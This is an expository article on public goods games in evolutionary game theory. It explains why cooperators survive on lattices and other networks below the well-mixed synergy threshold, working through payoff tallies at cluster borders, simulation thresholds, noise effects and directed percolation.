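# Network reciprocity in public goods games: why cooperators survive below the well-mixed synergy threshold

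## The game, the threshold in a mixed population, and play on a network

A public goods game is a model of shared production in which some members of a group contribute resources to create a benefit, and every member gets an equal share of it, whether or not they contributed. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a colony of microbes in which some cells use resources to make and release a chemical. The chemical spreads quickly, so cells that release none gain as much from it as the producers do, without using resources to make it.

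Most of the work on this subject belongs to evolutionary game theory, in which players do not reason about what to do. They copy others who earn more or, in the biological reading, leave offspring in proportion to what they earn. A cooperator is a player who always contributes, and a defector is one who never does. When groups form at random in a large population, cooperators die out unless each contribution grows by a factor larger than the number of players sharing it. On many networks, where players meet and imitate only their neighbours, cooperators survive at smaller factors. That effect is network reciprocity. (The word "reciprocity" is loose here. Cooperators in these models contribute whatever the others did before, and what they get back comes from having other cooperators close by.)

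The idea began with games between two players. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, trace it to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May, who had each player interact only with a few neighbours on a grid and found that cooperators survived in clusters. Ten years later Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, put groups of five on a grid and found similar clustering. In 2006 Nowak used the name "network reciprocity" to generalise the older "spatial reciprocity" to networks of any shape.

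### The dilemma inside one group

Each of G players either puts an amount c into a common pot or puts in nothing. The pot then grows by the synergy factor r, which is larger than 1, and all G players split it equally. If n of them contribute, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: rnc/G − c
- defector: rnc/G

Take a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1. Each unit in the pot becomes three, and each player's share of those three is 0.6. What a player earns then depends on how many of the other four contribute:

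| Other contributors | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player earns 0.4 more by defecting. Yet each player earns 2 if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does. The difference of 0.4 is 1 − r/G, the part of a contributed unit that the contributor does not get back. The fraction r/G, here 0.6, is the normalised synergy factor. It is more useful than r for comparing groups of different sizes, because the same r returns more of each contribution to the contributor in a group of four than in a group of twenty.

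The dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and G. When r is below 1, contributions shrink and even a fully cooperative group loses. In the typical laboratory experiment that Szabó and Hauert describe, four people receive $10 each and the experimenter doubles whatever they put in the pool, so r = 2 and G = 4. If all contribute everything, each ends with $20, but each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who contributed it. With two players and a fixed contribution, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between pairs.

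### The threshold when groups form at random

Suppose the population is very large and well mixed, meaning that every group is drawn from it at random. A player's income from the pot comes partly from the player's own contribution and partly from those of the other G − 1 members.

Cooperators and defectors receive the same average payoff from the other players' contributions. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a random group contains on average (G − 1)x cooperators besides the player in question, whichever type that player is. This payoff cancels when we subtract the defectors' average payoff from the cooperators', leaving only the effect of a cooperator's own contribution, which costs c and returns rc/G to that player. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if r > G, and less if r < G. The difference, c(r/G − 1), does not depend on x, so when r < G cooperators are at the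 same disadvantage whether they are rare or common.

The usual equation for imitation in a large population, the replicator equation, turns this difference into a rate of change:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) · c(r/G − 1)

Below r = G the rate is negative for every mixture, and the population moves to full defection. Above r = G it moves to full cooperation. Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, put the switch at r = 5 for groups of five, with no range of r in which the two types coexist. The switch is abrupt because the game is linear, meaning that each extra contribution adds the same amount to the pot. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) also gives the linear game a single sharp threshold equal to the group size.

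Real and simulated populations are finite, which moves the threshold up a little. In a population of N players with i cooperators, a cooperator draws its groupmates from the N − 1 others, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector draws from N − 1 others of whom i cooperate. The cooperator cannot meet itself, so its groups contain slightly fewer other cooperators, by (G − 1)/(N − 1) on average. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, work out the payoffs for groups drawn in this way, and the difference between cooperators and defectors comes to

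c · [r(N − G)/(G(N − 1)) − 1]

This is positive only if

r > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

For groups of five, the threshold is 495/95, or about 5.21, in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of ten. In a population of 1,000 it is 5.02, and the correction hardly matters. When the whole population forms a single group, N equals G, the denominator is zero and no synergy factor is large enough, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and defectors always earn more than cooperators by exactly the cost of contributing.

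Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via freedom to coercion*, simulated a population of 100 with random groups of five and r = 3, well under the threshold of 5.21. They also included players who contributed and paid to fine defectors. When everyone had to take part, defectors eventually took over, even when the whole population started as punishers.

One expression covers both the infinite and the finite case, and it also indicates what a network would have to change. Let d be the number of additional cooperators that a cooperator finds among its groupmates, on average, compared with a defector. Cooperators then earn more on average when

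r > G/(1 + d)

In a large mixed population, d is zero and the threshold is G. In a finite one, d is slightly negative, and if the whole population plays in a single group, d is −1 and the threshold is infinite. If cooperators had one more cooperating co-player per group than defectors, d would be 1 and the threshold for groups of five would fall to 2.5. With complete segregation, d would be G − 1 and the threshold would be 1.

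### What changes when r exceeds the group size

Above r = G, a contributor gets back more than it put in, even if nobody else contributes. A self-interested player who understood the rules would contribute, so there is no dilemma. Cooperation at r = 6 in groups of five, for example, does not require a network. The evidence for network reciprocity is that cooperators do well when r < G.

However, imitators respond to who earns more, and a contribution can benefit the contributor but benefit the others in the group more. In the same population of 100 with r = 5.1, a contributed unit returns 1.02 to the contributor, for a gain of 0.02, while each of the four others in the group gains the full 1.02. Defectors still earn about 0.02 more on average than cooperators, so imitation spreads defection.

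Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, found the extreme case of this on the fully connected network, where all players are neighbours. Every group is the whole population, and cooperation is never favoured, even when r is larger than the number of players. They conclude that the personal return from contributing can spread cooperation only if the network splits the population into separate groups, so that a cooperator can earn more than a defector it competes with. So r > G does not guarantee cooperation among imitators, and a network can favour cooperation even when r is below G.

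### Groups on a network

On a network, players occupy the nodes, and links join each player to its neighbours. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. Each player hosts a group of itself and its neighbours, and also joins the group that each neighbour hosts, for k + 1 groups in all. If everyone has the same degree, every group has G = k + 1 members. The most common test case is the square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, so G is 5 and each player takes part in five games at once. Modellers usually join the opposite edges of the grid so that no player sits at a border.

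In a well-mixed population, the scheme gives the same expected payoffs as drawing groups at random. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) shows this for finite populations by splitting each player's income into games it hosts and games it joins. Any difference that appears on a network therefore comes from the network.

On the square lattice, a player shares pots with its four neighbours and with eight more players two steps away. It shares two groups with each direct neighbour and each diagonal player, and one with each player two steps away in a straight line. Two unlinked players can thus affect each other's income directly, which does not happen when linked players interact only in pairs.

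In the version that Perc and colleagues present as the basic set-up, a player's payoff is the sum over all its groups, and a cooperator pays the contribution again in each one. With c = 1:

payoff = sum over the player's groups of [r × (cooperators in the group)/G − s]

where s is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector.

Playing on a square lattice does not soften the dilemma for an individual. If one player switches from defecting to contributing while everyone else keeps the same strategy, it contributes 5 units, one per group, and gets back r/5 from each of the five pots, or r in total. Its payoff changes by r − 5, whatever its neighbours do. Switching therefore lowers its payoff whenever r < 5, as in a mixed population, even in the middle of a cluster of cooperators.

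What differs is the company. In a mixed population the contributions of others cancel out of the comparison, because both types meet the same number of cooperators. On a network they need not. Players copy their neighbours, so copies of a strategy appear next to the original, and cooperators come to have more cooperators around them than defectors do. The quantity d becomes positive. (The formula G/(1 + d) is only a rough guide at this point. It compares averages over the whole population, whereas strategies on a network change hands at the borders between cooperators and defectors, and the outcome depends on who earns more there.)

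Papers differ in how they calculate a player's payoff. Wang and Su average the payoffs from all of a player's groups and treat the sum as a variant. The two differ only by the constant factor G when all players have the same degree. Otherwise, players with more neighbours play more games, so the choice can affect which players appear successful. Szabó and Hauert count only the game that each player hosts, to speed up their simulations. They expect this to change the results only slightly, but the thresholds differ from those obtained by counting all of a player's games.

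### How strategies spread

Payoffs matter only through the rule by which players copy one another, the update rule. Most simulations use pairwise comparison. A randomly chosen player looks at one randomly chosen neighbour, and both collect their payoffs from all their groups. The player then adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K])

K is the imitation noise. If the two payoffs are equal, the player copies the neighbour with probability one half. With K = 0.5, a player copies a neighbour who earns one unit more with probability 0.88, and one who earns one unit less with probability 0.12. As K approaches zero, the probability of copying approaches one for a better-off neighbour and zero for a worse-off one. As K grows very large, it approaches one half regardless of payoffs. Javarone and Battiston describe 0.5 as a common choice for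 a population that mostly follows payoffs but makes some mistakes.

Values of K from different papers are not always comparable. Perc and colleagues divide the payoff difference by G × K, to allow for the number of groups. In groups of five, with K again at 0.5, the probability of copying a neighbour who earns one unit more is then 0.60 instead of 0.88.

Mathematical work often uses death-birth updating instead. A randomly chosen player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place with a copy of themselves. Each neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness, which rises with its payoff. The dead player's payoff does not affect the outcome. Under pairwise comparison a player competes with a direct neighbour, but here the competitors are neighbours of the same vacant place, so they can be two steps apart. In a public goods game, players two steps apart also share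 pots, and this combination of competing and sharing affects the mathematical results.

Those results mostly assume weak selection, in which payoffs have very little effect on the odds of being copied. Wang and Szolnoki (2023) explain in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* that this assumption makes the equations tractable, whereas the evidence for stronger selection comes mainly from simulation. In the pairwise comparison formula, weak selection corresponds to a very large K, far above the value of around 0.5 used in typical simulations.

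### Surviving and being favoured

Simulators and mathematicians also measure success differently, and a threshold of one kind cannot stand in for the other.

A simulation usually starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random on a large network, and runs until their proportions settle. Repeating this at different values of r gives two thresholds. The survival threshold is the lowest r at which cooperators persist alongside defectors, and the dominance threshold is the r above which defectors die out. For the square lattice with K = 0.5, Javarone and Battiston cite values of 3.75 and 5.5, on either side of the well-mixed threshold of 5. Some cooperators therefore survive on the lattice when r is between 3.75 and 5, where a well-mixed population would lose them all, and some defectors survive between 5 and 5.5, where a well-mixed population would have only cooperators.

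Here, "persist" means to last for the whole simulation, which in Javarone and Battiston's case runs for up to a million updates per player. Coexistence cannot be permanent in a finite population without mutation, because chance eventually removes one type and the remaining players have no other strategy to imitate. Perc and colleagues recommend square lattices of 200 to 1,600 players on a side, depending on conditions, because a type can vanish by accident on smaller ones.

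The analysis starts with one cooperator in a population of N players, where everyone else defects. Eventually, the cooperator's strategy either disappears or spreads to everyone. If payoffs had no influence, each player would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy spreads to everyone, so the cooperator would succeed with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher than 1/N, and the critical synergy factor r* is the value of r above which this happens.

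A cooperator favoured in this sense can still be very unlikely to take over. In a population of 100, the benchmark is 1 per cent, so a cooperator that takes over 1.1 per cent of the time counts as favoured, although it dies out in nearly 99 cases out of 100. A few hundred simulation runs can't reveal differences this small, so Wang and Su used between a million and a billion runs for given settings to check their formulas.

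The starting point also matters. A lone cooperator on the square lattice contributes to five pots and earns r − 5, while each neighbouring defector draws on two of those pots and earns 2r/5. The cooperator out-earns its neighbours only when r exceeds 25/3, or about 8.3, far above the 3.75 at which cooperators survive from a mixed start. Under strong selection, a single cooperator at r = 4 would almost certainly disappear. Under weak selection, its strategy can spread by chance for a while, and its descendants may already form a cluster by the time payoffs have had much cumulative effect. This is why r* can be lower than the value at which a lone cooperator out-earns the defectors around it.

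## Simulations on the square lattice: how clusters of cooperators hold out

Cooperators that start in a random mixture on the square lattice survive at values of r where a single cooperator would die out, because they form clusters. The payoff formula gives the earnings of cooperators and defectors at the edge of a cluster, and comparing them in a few cases explains much of what happens in the simulations.

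### Counting contributions at a border

Each contribution to a pot is worth r/5 to every player who shares that pot, so a player's income is r/5 times the number of contributions made to its pots. A cooperator's own contributions add 5 to this count, one for each group it belongs to. Each cooperator directly next to a player or diagonal to it adds 2, because they share two pots, and each cooperator two steps away in a straight line adds 1. If the player and everyone nearby cooperate, the count is 5 + 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 25. A cooperator's net payoff is its income minus the 5 units it contributes.

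Take a straight border, with cooperators filling the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator at the border has three cooperators directly next to it and two diagonal to it, which add 10, and three more two steps away, which add 3. With its own 5, its tally is 18. The defector facing it has one cooperator directly next to it, two diagonal to it and one two steps away, for a tally of 7. Their payoffs are:

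- border cooperator: 18r/5 − 5
- border defector: 7r/5

The cooperator earns more than the defector if 11r/5 > 5, or r > 25/11 (about 2.27). At r = 3, the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2. The cooperator would still gain 2 by switching to defection, but the defector it might imitate earns less than it does.

In general, a cooperator out-earns a neighbouring defector if r is greater than 25 divided by the difference between their tallies. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, derive the same rule from the same weights of 5, 2 and 1. It gives these values:

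| Arrangement | Cooperator's tally | Neighbouring defector's tally | Cooperator earns more if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 18 | 7 | 25/11 (2.27) |
| Diagonal border | 17 | 8 | 25/9 (2.78) |
| Corner of a large square block of cooperators | 13 | 5 | 25/8 (3.13) |
| Two-by-two block of cooperators among defectors | 11 | 5 | 25/6 (4.17) |
| Step in a straight border | 15 | 10 | 5 |
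| Cooperator jutting out from a straight border, against the defector beside it | 12 | 9 | 25/3 (8.33) |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 5 | 2 | 25/3 (8.33) |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 23 | 20 | 25/3 (8.33) |

(A step is a place where an extra row of cooperators ends partway along the border. The comparison there is between the last cooperator in the row and the defector next to it.)

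The value 25/3 recurs because a cooperator's contributions add 5 to its own tally and 2 to that of a directly neighbouring defector, a lead of only 3. Any further lead has to come from other cooperators who are closer to it than to the defector. They add 8 on a straight border, 6 on a diagonal border and only 2 at a step. A lone cooperator gets no further lead.

The table also applies when the two types are exchanged, because each tally becomes 25 minus its old value and the differences stay the same. For example, a two-by-two block of defectors surrounded by cooperators earns less than its neighbours once r exceeds 25/6. So whichever type is the minority, cooperators do better against defectors when the two types are separated than when they are mixed.

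### How big a cluster has to be

At r = 4, cooperators earn more than neighbouring defectors along straight and diagonal borders and at the corners of large blocks. But in a connected group of only one, two or three cooperators, each member earns less than the defectors next to it. Even the best-placed member, at the end of an L-shaped trio, needs r above 4.17 to earn more than a neighbouring defector.

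Flores and colleagues tested this by placing a single cluster of cooperators among defectors, at r = 4 and with almost no imitation noise (K = 0.001). They ran 1,000 simulations for each cluster size. Clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. Larger clusters survived more often, but beyond about the size of a three-by-three block, adding cooperators generally made no difference. This fits the table, because the corners of a three-by-three block hold out at r above 3.13 and the middles of its sides at r above 2.78. Clusters that survived spread until cooperators made up about 54 per cent of the lattice, the same share as in simulations that started with a random half-and-half mixture.

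In a random half-and-half mixture, a given three-by-three square consists entirely of cooperators with probability 1/512, so a lattice of 100 by 100 players starts with about 20 such blocks. If only 10 per cent of players cooperate at first, the probability is one in a billion. Flores and colleagues found that cooperation did not survive on the square lattice from a random start at that density.

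### The standard simulations

Later work followed the method of Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. They started with a random half-and-half mixture of cooperators and defectors on square lattices of 400 to 1,600 players on a side. They counted each player's payoffs from all five of its groups and updated strategies by pairwise comparison. Each full step had as many comparisons as there were players, so each player had one chance on average to pass on its strategy. They ran the simulations for up to 100,000 full steps before measuring the fraction of cooperators, and repeated this over a range of synergy factors and noise levels.

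At K = 0.5, the survival threshold is 3.74 and the dominance threshold is 5.49. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) use the survival threshold as a benchmark in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, treating conditions for cooperation as harsh below it and lenient above it. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) give the same two values in *Punish, but not too hard*, and Szolnoki and Perc (2012) put the lower one at 3.748 in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*. Javarone and Battiston found nearly the same thresholds in simulations of 10,000 players, averaging 100 runs for each setting.

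At r = 3.74, a cooperator gets back 75 per cent of each unit it contributes, compared with 100 per cent at the well-mixed threshold. Both thresholds depend on the noise level. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) chose K = 0.5 in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* because it gives typical low-noise behaviour and lets the simulation settle reasonably fast.

In a random starting arrangement, before any clusters have formed, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have equally many other cooperators around them on average, so the cooperator's tally is only 3 higher. At r = 4 the cooperator earns 2.6 less than the defector. Defectors therefore spread at first, and cooperators recover only if enough compact clusters survive. Helbing and colleagues observed this sequence in a five-group game that also included cooperators who paid to fine defectors. Defectors took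 over almost the whole lattice before the few remaining clusters of cooperative players grew.

### Why the survival threshold lies above the border values

Cooperators die out below r = 3.74, even though they can win on a straight border at r = 2.27 and on a diagonal one at r = 2.78, because borders do not stay straight. Players change strategy one at a time, so the first defector to convert on a straight border becomes a cooperator jutting out into the defectors' side. It then has a defector on either side and loses to them unless r exceeds 25/3.

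At r = 3.74 and K = 0.5, a defector on a straight border that compares itself with the cooperator facing it copies that cooperator 99.8 per cent of the time. The new cooperator then copies a defector beside it on the border in 99.6 per cent of comparisons. Two of its four neighbours are such defectors, so it goes back to defecting in about half of all its comparisons. Each of those two defectors has a cooperator behind it, which it picks for comparison a quarter of the time and then almost always copies. The new cooperator is therefore about as likely to revert as to gain a cooperating neighbour beside it.

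Cooperators gain ground by advancing from a solid row, and defectors gain it by spreading sideways along the bumps and notches this advance creates. Advancing cooperators sometimes surround a defector. A lone defector inside a cluster earns more than any of its neighbours when r is below 25/3, so it spreads and can break up the cluster. Fragments that are too small then lose ground on all sides. The survival threshold is the value of r at which cooperators' gains and losses balance across all the cluster shapes that occur. The values for straight and diagonal borders omit the sideways losses.

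Szolnoki and Perc estimated the threshold from the step alone, which they consider the most important place for how a border moves. There, the last cooperator in the row and the defector next to it receive equal amounts from everyone else's pots, once the cooperator's own contributions are set aside. They break even at r = 5, the same value as for a mixed population. The simulated threshold of 3.74 is well below this estimate, so the forward moves of cooperators must matter too.

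Nobody has derived the 3.74 threshold from border shapes by hand, and simple approximations are inaccurate. Szabó and Hauert used one that tracks pairs of neighbours but not larger patterns. For their version of the game, in which a player's payoff comes only from the group it hosts, the approximation gave a survival threshold of 2.69, while their simulations gave 4.53. They attribute the gap to correlations among more than two players, which means that the shapes of clusters matter.

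Their threshold is also well above 3.74, although the noise is comparable after adjusting for payoffs from one group instead of five. Their rule included a small cost of switching strategy. Flores and colleagues likewise found generally more cooperation when players collect from all their groups. They point out that a cooperator then benefits from its own contribution in five groups. If only the hosted group counts, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector receive the same share of the cooperator's contribution, so a lone cooperator earns less than its neighbours at any r.

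### Why defectors persist above r = 5

Above r = 5, cooperators win at steps as well as on straight borders, so large patches of defectors shrink, but small ones do not. At r = 5.2, a lone defector among cooperators has a tally of 20 and earns 20.8, while each cooperator next to it earns 18.9. Its neighbours copy it, and the patch grows to two. Each defector in a pair still earns more than any cooperator next to it, and a row of three still gains at its sides but loses at its ends. Once the patch is a two-by-two block, its members earn less than the cooperators next to them, and it shrinks.

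Rare cooperators can therefore spread from compact clusters once r is above 3.74, and rare defectors can spread from single players. Because each type has an advantage when it is rare, the two coexist for r between 3.74 and 5.49, which they cannot do in a large well-mixed population. As r increases over this range, the fraction of cooperators on the lattice rises steadily from zero to one.

Defectors disappear at r = 5.49, even though a lone defector keeps its advantage until r = 25/3. At r = 5.49, a lone defector is still about thirty times as likely to pass its strategy to a neighbour as to adopt the neighbour's. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, offer an explanation from a related case, random networks on which each player has four neighbours and collects a payoff only from the group it hosts. For r above 5 on these networks,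 a lone defector earns exactly 1 more than its neighbours, but any defector in a larger patch earns less than the cooperators next to it.

Without noise, each patch therefore alternates between one defector and two. Either defector in a pair may convert, so the patch wanders over the network. When two patches meet, they merge and shrink to a single small one. Takiguchi and Nemoto found in simulations of up to 100,000 players that the number of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time until only one patch remained. That last patch never disappears unless there is noise, which occasionally makes a lone defector copy a cooperator who earns less.

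Something similar probably happens on the square lattice. Patches of defectors can grow a little larger and split, but they also merge and die out. Defectors survive only if patches split as fast as they are lost, and at K = 0.5 splitting becomes too slow well before r reaches 25/3.

### How cooperators vanish at the survival threshold

Physicists call the change at r = 3.74 a phase transition, because the population as a whole settles into a different state when r passes a critical value. The transition is continuous, meaning that the fraction of cooperators falls to zero without a jump as r decreases to the threshold.

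Szabó and Hauert described how, just above the threshold, cooperators on the lattice live in isolated colonies that wander at random. A colony can split in two, merge with another or die out. Cooperation lasts if splitting keeps pace with merging and death. Otherwise, the last colony eventually disappears, and cooperation cannot return.

An infection behaves in the same way if people catch it only from one another. It either keeps finding new hosts or dies out for good. The standard mathematical model of such processes is directed percolation, whose name comes from the picture of a liquid seeping downwards through a porous material and either running dry or getting through. Many systems with quite different rules vanish according to the same law close to their thresholds. For directed percolation on a two-dimensional lattice, the law is:

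fraction remaining ∝ (distance above the threshold)^0.584

Halving the distance between r and the threshold reduces the fraction of cooperators by only a third, so most of the decline happens very close to the threshold.

Szabó and Hauert measured an exponent of 0.55 ± 0.03 in their one-group version of the game, close to the theoretical value. The behaviour of the colonies supports the same conclusion. For the five-group game, Szolnoki and colleagues argued in 2011 that imitation resembles infection closely enough for the same law to apply, but they checked this in only a few cases because of the computing time required. Helbing and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.6 in five-group games with punishing players, at transitions where one strategy dies out.

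Much larger simulations have since confirmed directed percolation in another group game. In *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) had players on a triangular lattice play a three-player dilemma on every triangle. They placed one cooperator among defectors, set the payoffs at the survival threshold, and ran the simulation about 46 million times on lattices of up to 4,096 players on a side. The probability that any cooperators were left after time t fell as t to the power −0.45, which agrees with directed percolation. A two-player game on the same lattice had a different threshold but almost the same exponent. Directed percolation thus describes how cooperators vanish but does not give the synergy factor at which they do.

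### What happens when co-players change at every step

The lattice limits both the size of groups and the choice of co-players. To separate the two effects, Flores and colleagues kept the group size but drew each player's co-players at random from the whole population at every step. Cooperators then survived only if r was greater than G, and the range of coexistence disappeared. They report this result for both the one-group and the all-groups version without showing the data, but it matches the theory of mixed populations. Small groups alone therefore do not help cooperators. Clusters form because players repeatedly meet the same neighbours, whom they also imitate and are imitated by.

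In a second form of the control, the two players who compare payoffs always belong to each other's groups, while everyone else is drawn at random. This shows that playing with one's competitors is a handicap. In the one-group version, cooperators now die out at every r, because the defector always benefits from the cooperator it is competing with. In the all-groups version, they need an r above G. With the weights of the square lattice, the threshold is 25/3, because the cooperator's tally is again just 3 higher on average. Fixed neighbours without clustering would thus raise the threshold from 5, its value in a mixed population, to 8.33, but clustering brings it down to 3.74.

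### Lattice size, starting state and order of updating

Simulations on small lattices can give wrong results because one type may die out by chance, which can be mistaken for the other type stably taking over. The risk is greatest near either threshold, where one type is rare. Runs also take longer to settle there. Perc and colleagues' 2017 review recommends lattices of 400 to 7,200 players on a side and runs of 1,000 to a million full steps, depending on how close the simulation is to a threshold and how large the clusters grow.

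A simulation that ends with only cooperators or only defectors needs checking. Szolnoki and colleagues noted in 2011 that, when r is low enough, the descendants of a single defector can take over a lattice full of cooperators. A large enough compact block of cooperators can also sometimes take over a lattice of defectors. One way to check is to rerun the simulation with the two types starting in separate blocks and see which way the border moves.

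The problem is worse with three strategies. Szolnoki and colleagues simulated a game in which some cooperators also paid into a fund to punish defectors. On a lattice of 390 by 390 players, a random start ended with punishers everywhere. But when they arranged the starting state so that all three strategies met along borders, all three survived, and their mixture then invaded the punishers' territory. A random start led to the same outcome only when the lattice was more than 1,500 players on a side.

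The order in which players update also matters. Standard simulations update players one at a time. Updating everyone simultaneously can produce spurious results, especially when there is little or no noise, as Perc and colleagues warned in their 2013 review. For example, if all players on the lattice update at once and each copies its highest-earning neighbour, then when r is above 25/11, every defector along a straight border with cooperators converts in the same step. The border moves forward but stays straight, so it never forms the bumps and notches that defectors profit from.

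The difference is smaller in noisy simulations, but Guan, Wu and Wang (2007) found in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* that whether noise raises or lowers cooperation can depend on whether players update simultaneously or in turn. A threshold from a simulation with simultaneous updating is therefore not directly comparable with 3.74.

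## Simulations of other regular networks and of larger groups

The survival threshold of 3.74 comes from simulations of one network with one group size, which cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the groups. In their 2009 paper, Szolnoki and colleagues separated the two by simulating games with two different group structures on each of several regular networks, where every player has the same number of neighbours. In one game, each pair of linked players played a separate public goods game (G = 2). In the other, every player hosted a group made up of itself and its neighbours, as before.

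The networks differ mainly in whether they contain triangles, meaning three players who are all neighbours of one another. The clustering coefficient measures this as the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other.

| Network | Neighbours | Full group | Clustering coefficient | Best noise level for cooperators, pairs | Best noise level for cooperators, full groups |
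|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | 4 | 0 | moderate | lowest |
| Square lattice | 4 | 5 | 0 | moderate | lowest |
| Random regular network | 4 | 5 | close to 0 | moderate | lowest |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 7 | 2/5 | lowest | lowest |

On a random regular network, players are linked at random, so two neighbours of the same player are hardly ever neighbours themselves. To compare groups of different sizes, Szolnoki and colleagues divided both r and the noise K by G.

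### Pairs: cooperators need either triangles or some noise

When pairs play on the square lattice, the survival threshold is lowest at a moderate noise level. As noise approaches zero or becomes very large, the threshold returns to the well-mixed value, r = 2, so network reciprocity disappears. On the triangular lattice, the threshold is lowest without noise and rises steadily as noise increases.

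Two earlier papers had found the same split in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero or very close to it, so a higher b makes it harder for cooperators to survive. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, found that cooperators on the square lattice did best at a noise level of K = 0.32 and died out at any b above 1 as the noise approached zero. Even at the best noise level, cooperators there survive only up to a b of about 1.1, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. On the kagome lattice, where each player also has four neighbours but belongs to two triangles that meet only at that player, cooperators survived up to b = 1.5 without any noise.

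Triangles help cooperators at low noise if they overlap in chains that run across the whole network, so a high clustering coefficient alone is not enough. Szabó and colleagues also tried a lattice made of separate blocks of four players, where each player is linked to the other three in the block and to one player outside it. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, higher than the kagome lattice's 1/3, but cooperators fared almost exactly as they did on the square lattice.

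Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki explain in *Cooperation in noisy case* how cooperation spreads along such a chain. Their argument also works for the public goods game played in pairs. A player with four neighbours plays four games. A cooperator contributes one unit in each and gets back r/2 per unit, plus r/2 for every neighbour who cooperates. A defector gets only the r/2 for every cooperating neighbour.

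Suppose that one triangle consists of cooperators and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 3r − 4, and each defector next to it earns r/2, so if r is above 1.6, one of these defectors will copy the cooperator. The convert does badly because it has only one cooperating neighbour, and it may soon switch back. But while it cooperates, it raises the original cooperator's income to 3.5r − 4. The remaining defector in their shared triangle earns r from its two cooperating neighbours. This is still less than the original cooperator earns if r is above 1.6, so the last defector can convert too. Each member of the new triangle then has two cooperating neighbours within it, and the process can repeat in the next triangle.

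On the square lattice, a growing row of cooperators never reaches a stable stage of this kind. The last cooperator in an unfinished row and the defector beside it each have two cooperating neighbours, so the cooperator earns 3r − 4 and the defector earns r. When r is below 2, the defector earns more, and rows shrink from their ends. Some noise helps clusters grow past such places because defectors then occasionally copy a cooperator who earns less. With very high noise, payoffs hardly matter and clusters lose their advantage.

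Whether triangles help cooperators depends on the noise level, K. Vukov and colleagues compared four networks on which everyone has four neighbours. A random network built of triangles was best for cooperators at low noise, but above K = 0.4 a random network with practically no triangles was better. On that second network, cooperators did best at a K of about 0.37.

### Full groups: low noise is best on every network tested

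When Szolnoki and colleagues switched from pairs to full groups, cooperators no longer needed noise. On the square, honeycomb and random regular networks, the survival threshold fell steadily as the noise approached zero, as it already had with pairs on the triangular lattice. It was also further below the well-mixed threshold than with pairs. In the curves that Perc and colleagues reproduce in their 2013 review, the threshold with pairs is at most 16 per cent below G on any of the three lattices. With groups of five on the square lattice, it is 25 per cent below G at K = 0.5.

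Even less noise would lower the threshold a little more. Without noise, the outcome for groups of five can change only where r equals 25 divided by a whole number, as Takiguchi and Nemoto point out. Since the threshold falls from 3.74 as noise decreases, it must end at 25/7 (about 3.57) or at a lower value of that form.

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to shared group membership. On the square lattice, two neighbours of the same host are not linked to each other, but they share the host's pot, so the three players form a triangle for payoffs. The network has not changed, and players still copy only their direct neighbours.

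The effect is easy to see at cluster borders. The table gives the value of r/G above which a cooperator on the square lattice earns more than the defector facing it. The figures for pairs come from the payoffs above, and those for groups come from the tallies for the five-player game.

| Arrangement | Pairs | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Corner of a large square block | 0.80 | 0.63 |
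| Diagonal border | 1 | 0.56 |
| Step in a straight border | 1 | 1 |

When players interact in pairs, cooperators can hold a diagonal border only if r exceeds G, because a cooperator and a defector on either side of it each have two cooperating neighbours. When they interact in groups, the cooperator also gains from players two places behind it, who are too far away to help the defector as much. Steps in the border are the only places that remain as hard for cooperators to hold as they are with pairs.

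The triangular lattice is one check on this explanation. Because it already has overlapping triangles, indirect links should not change how its threshold depends on noise, and they do not. Flores and colleagues provide another check with the version of the game in which players collect only from the group they host. A player's payoff then depends only on its own strategy and those of its direct neighbours, as in pairwise games, so triangles should matter again. At K = 0.001, cooperators on the square lattice died out whenever r was below G, but on the kagome lattice, the triangular lattice and a square lattice with eight neighbours per player, they survived once r was above G/2.

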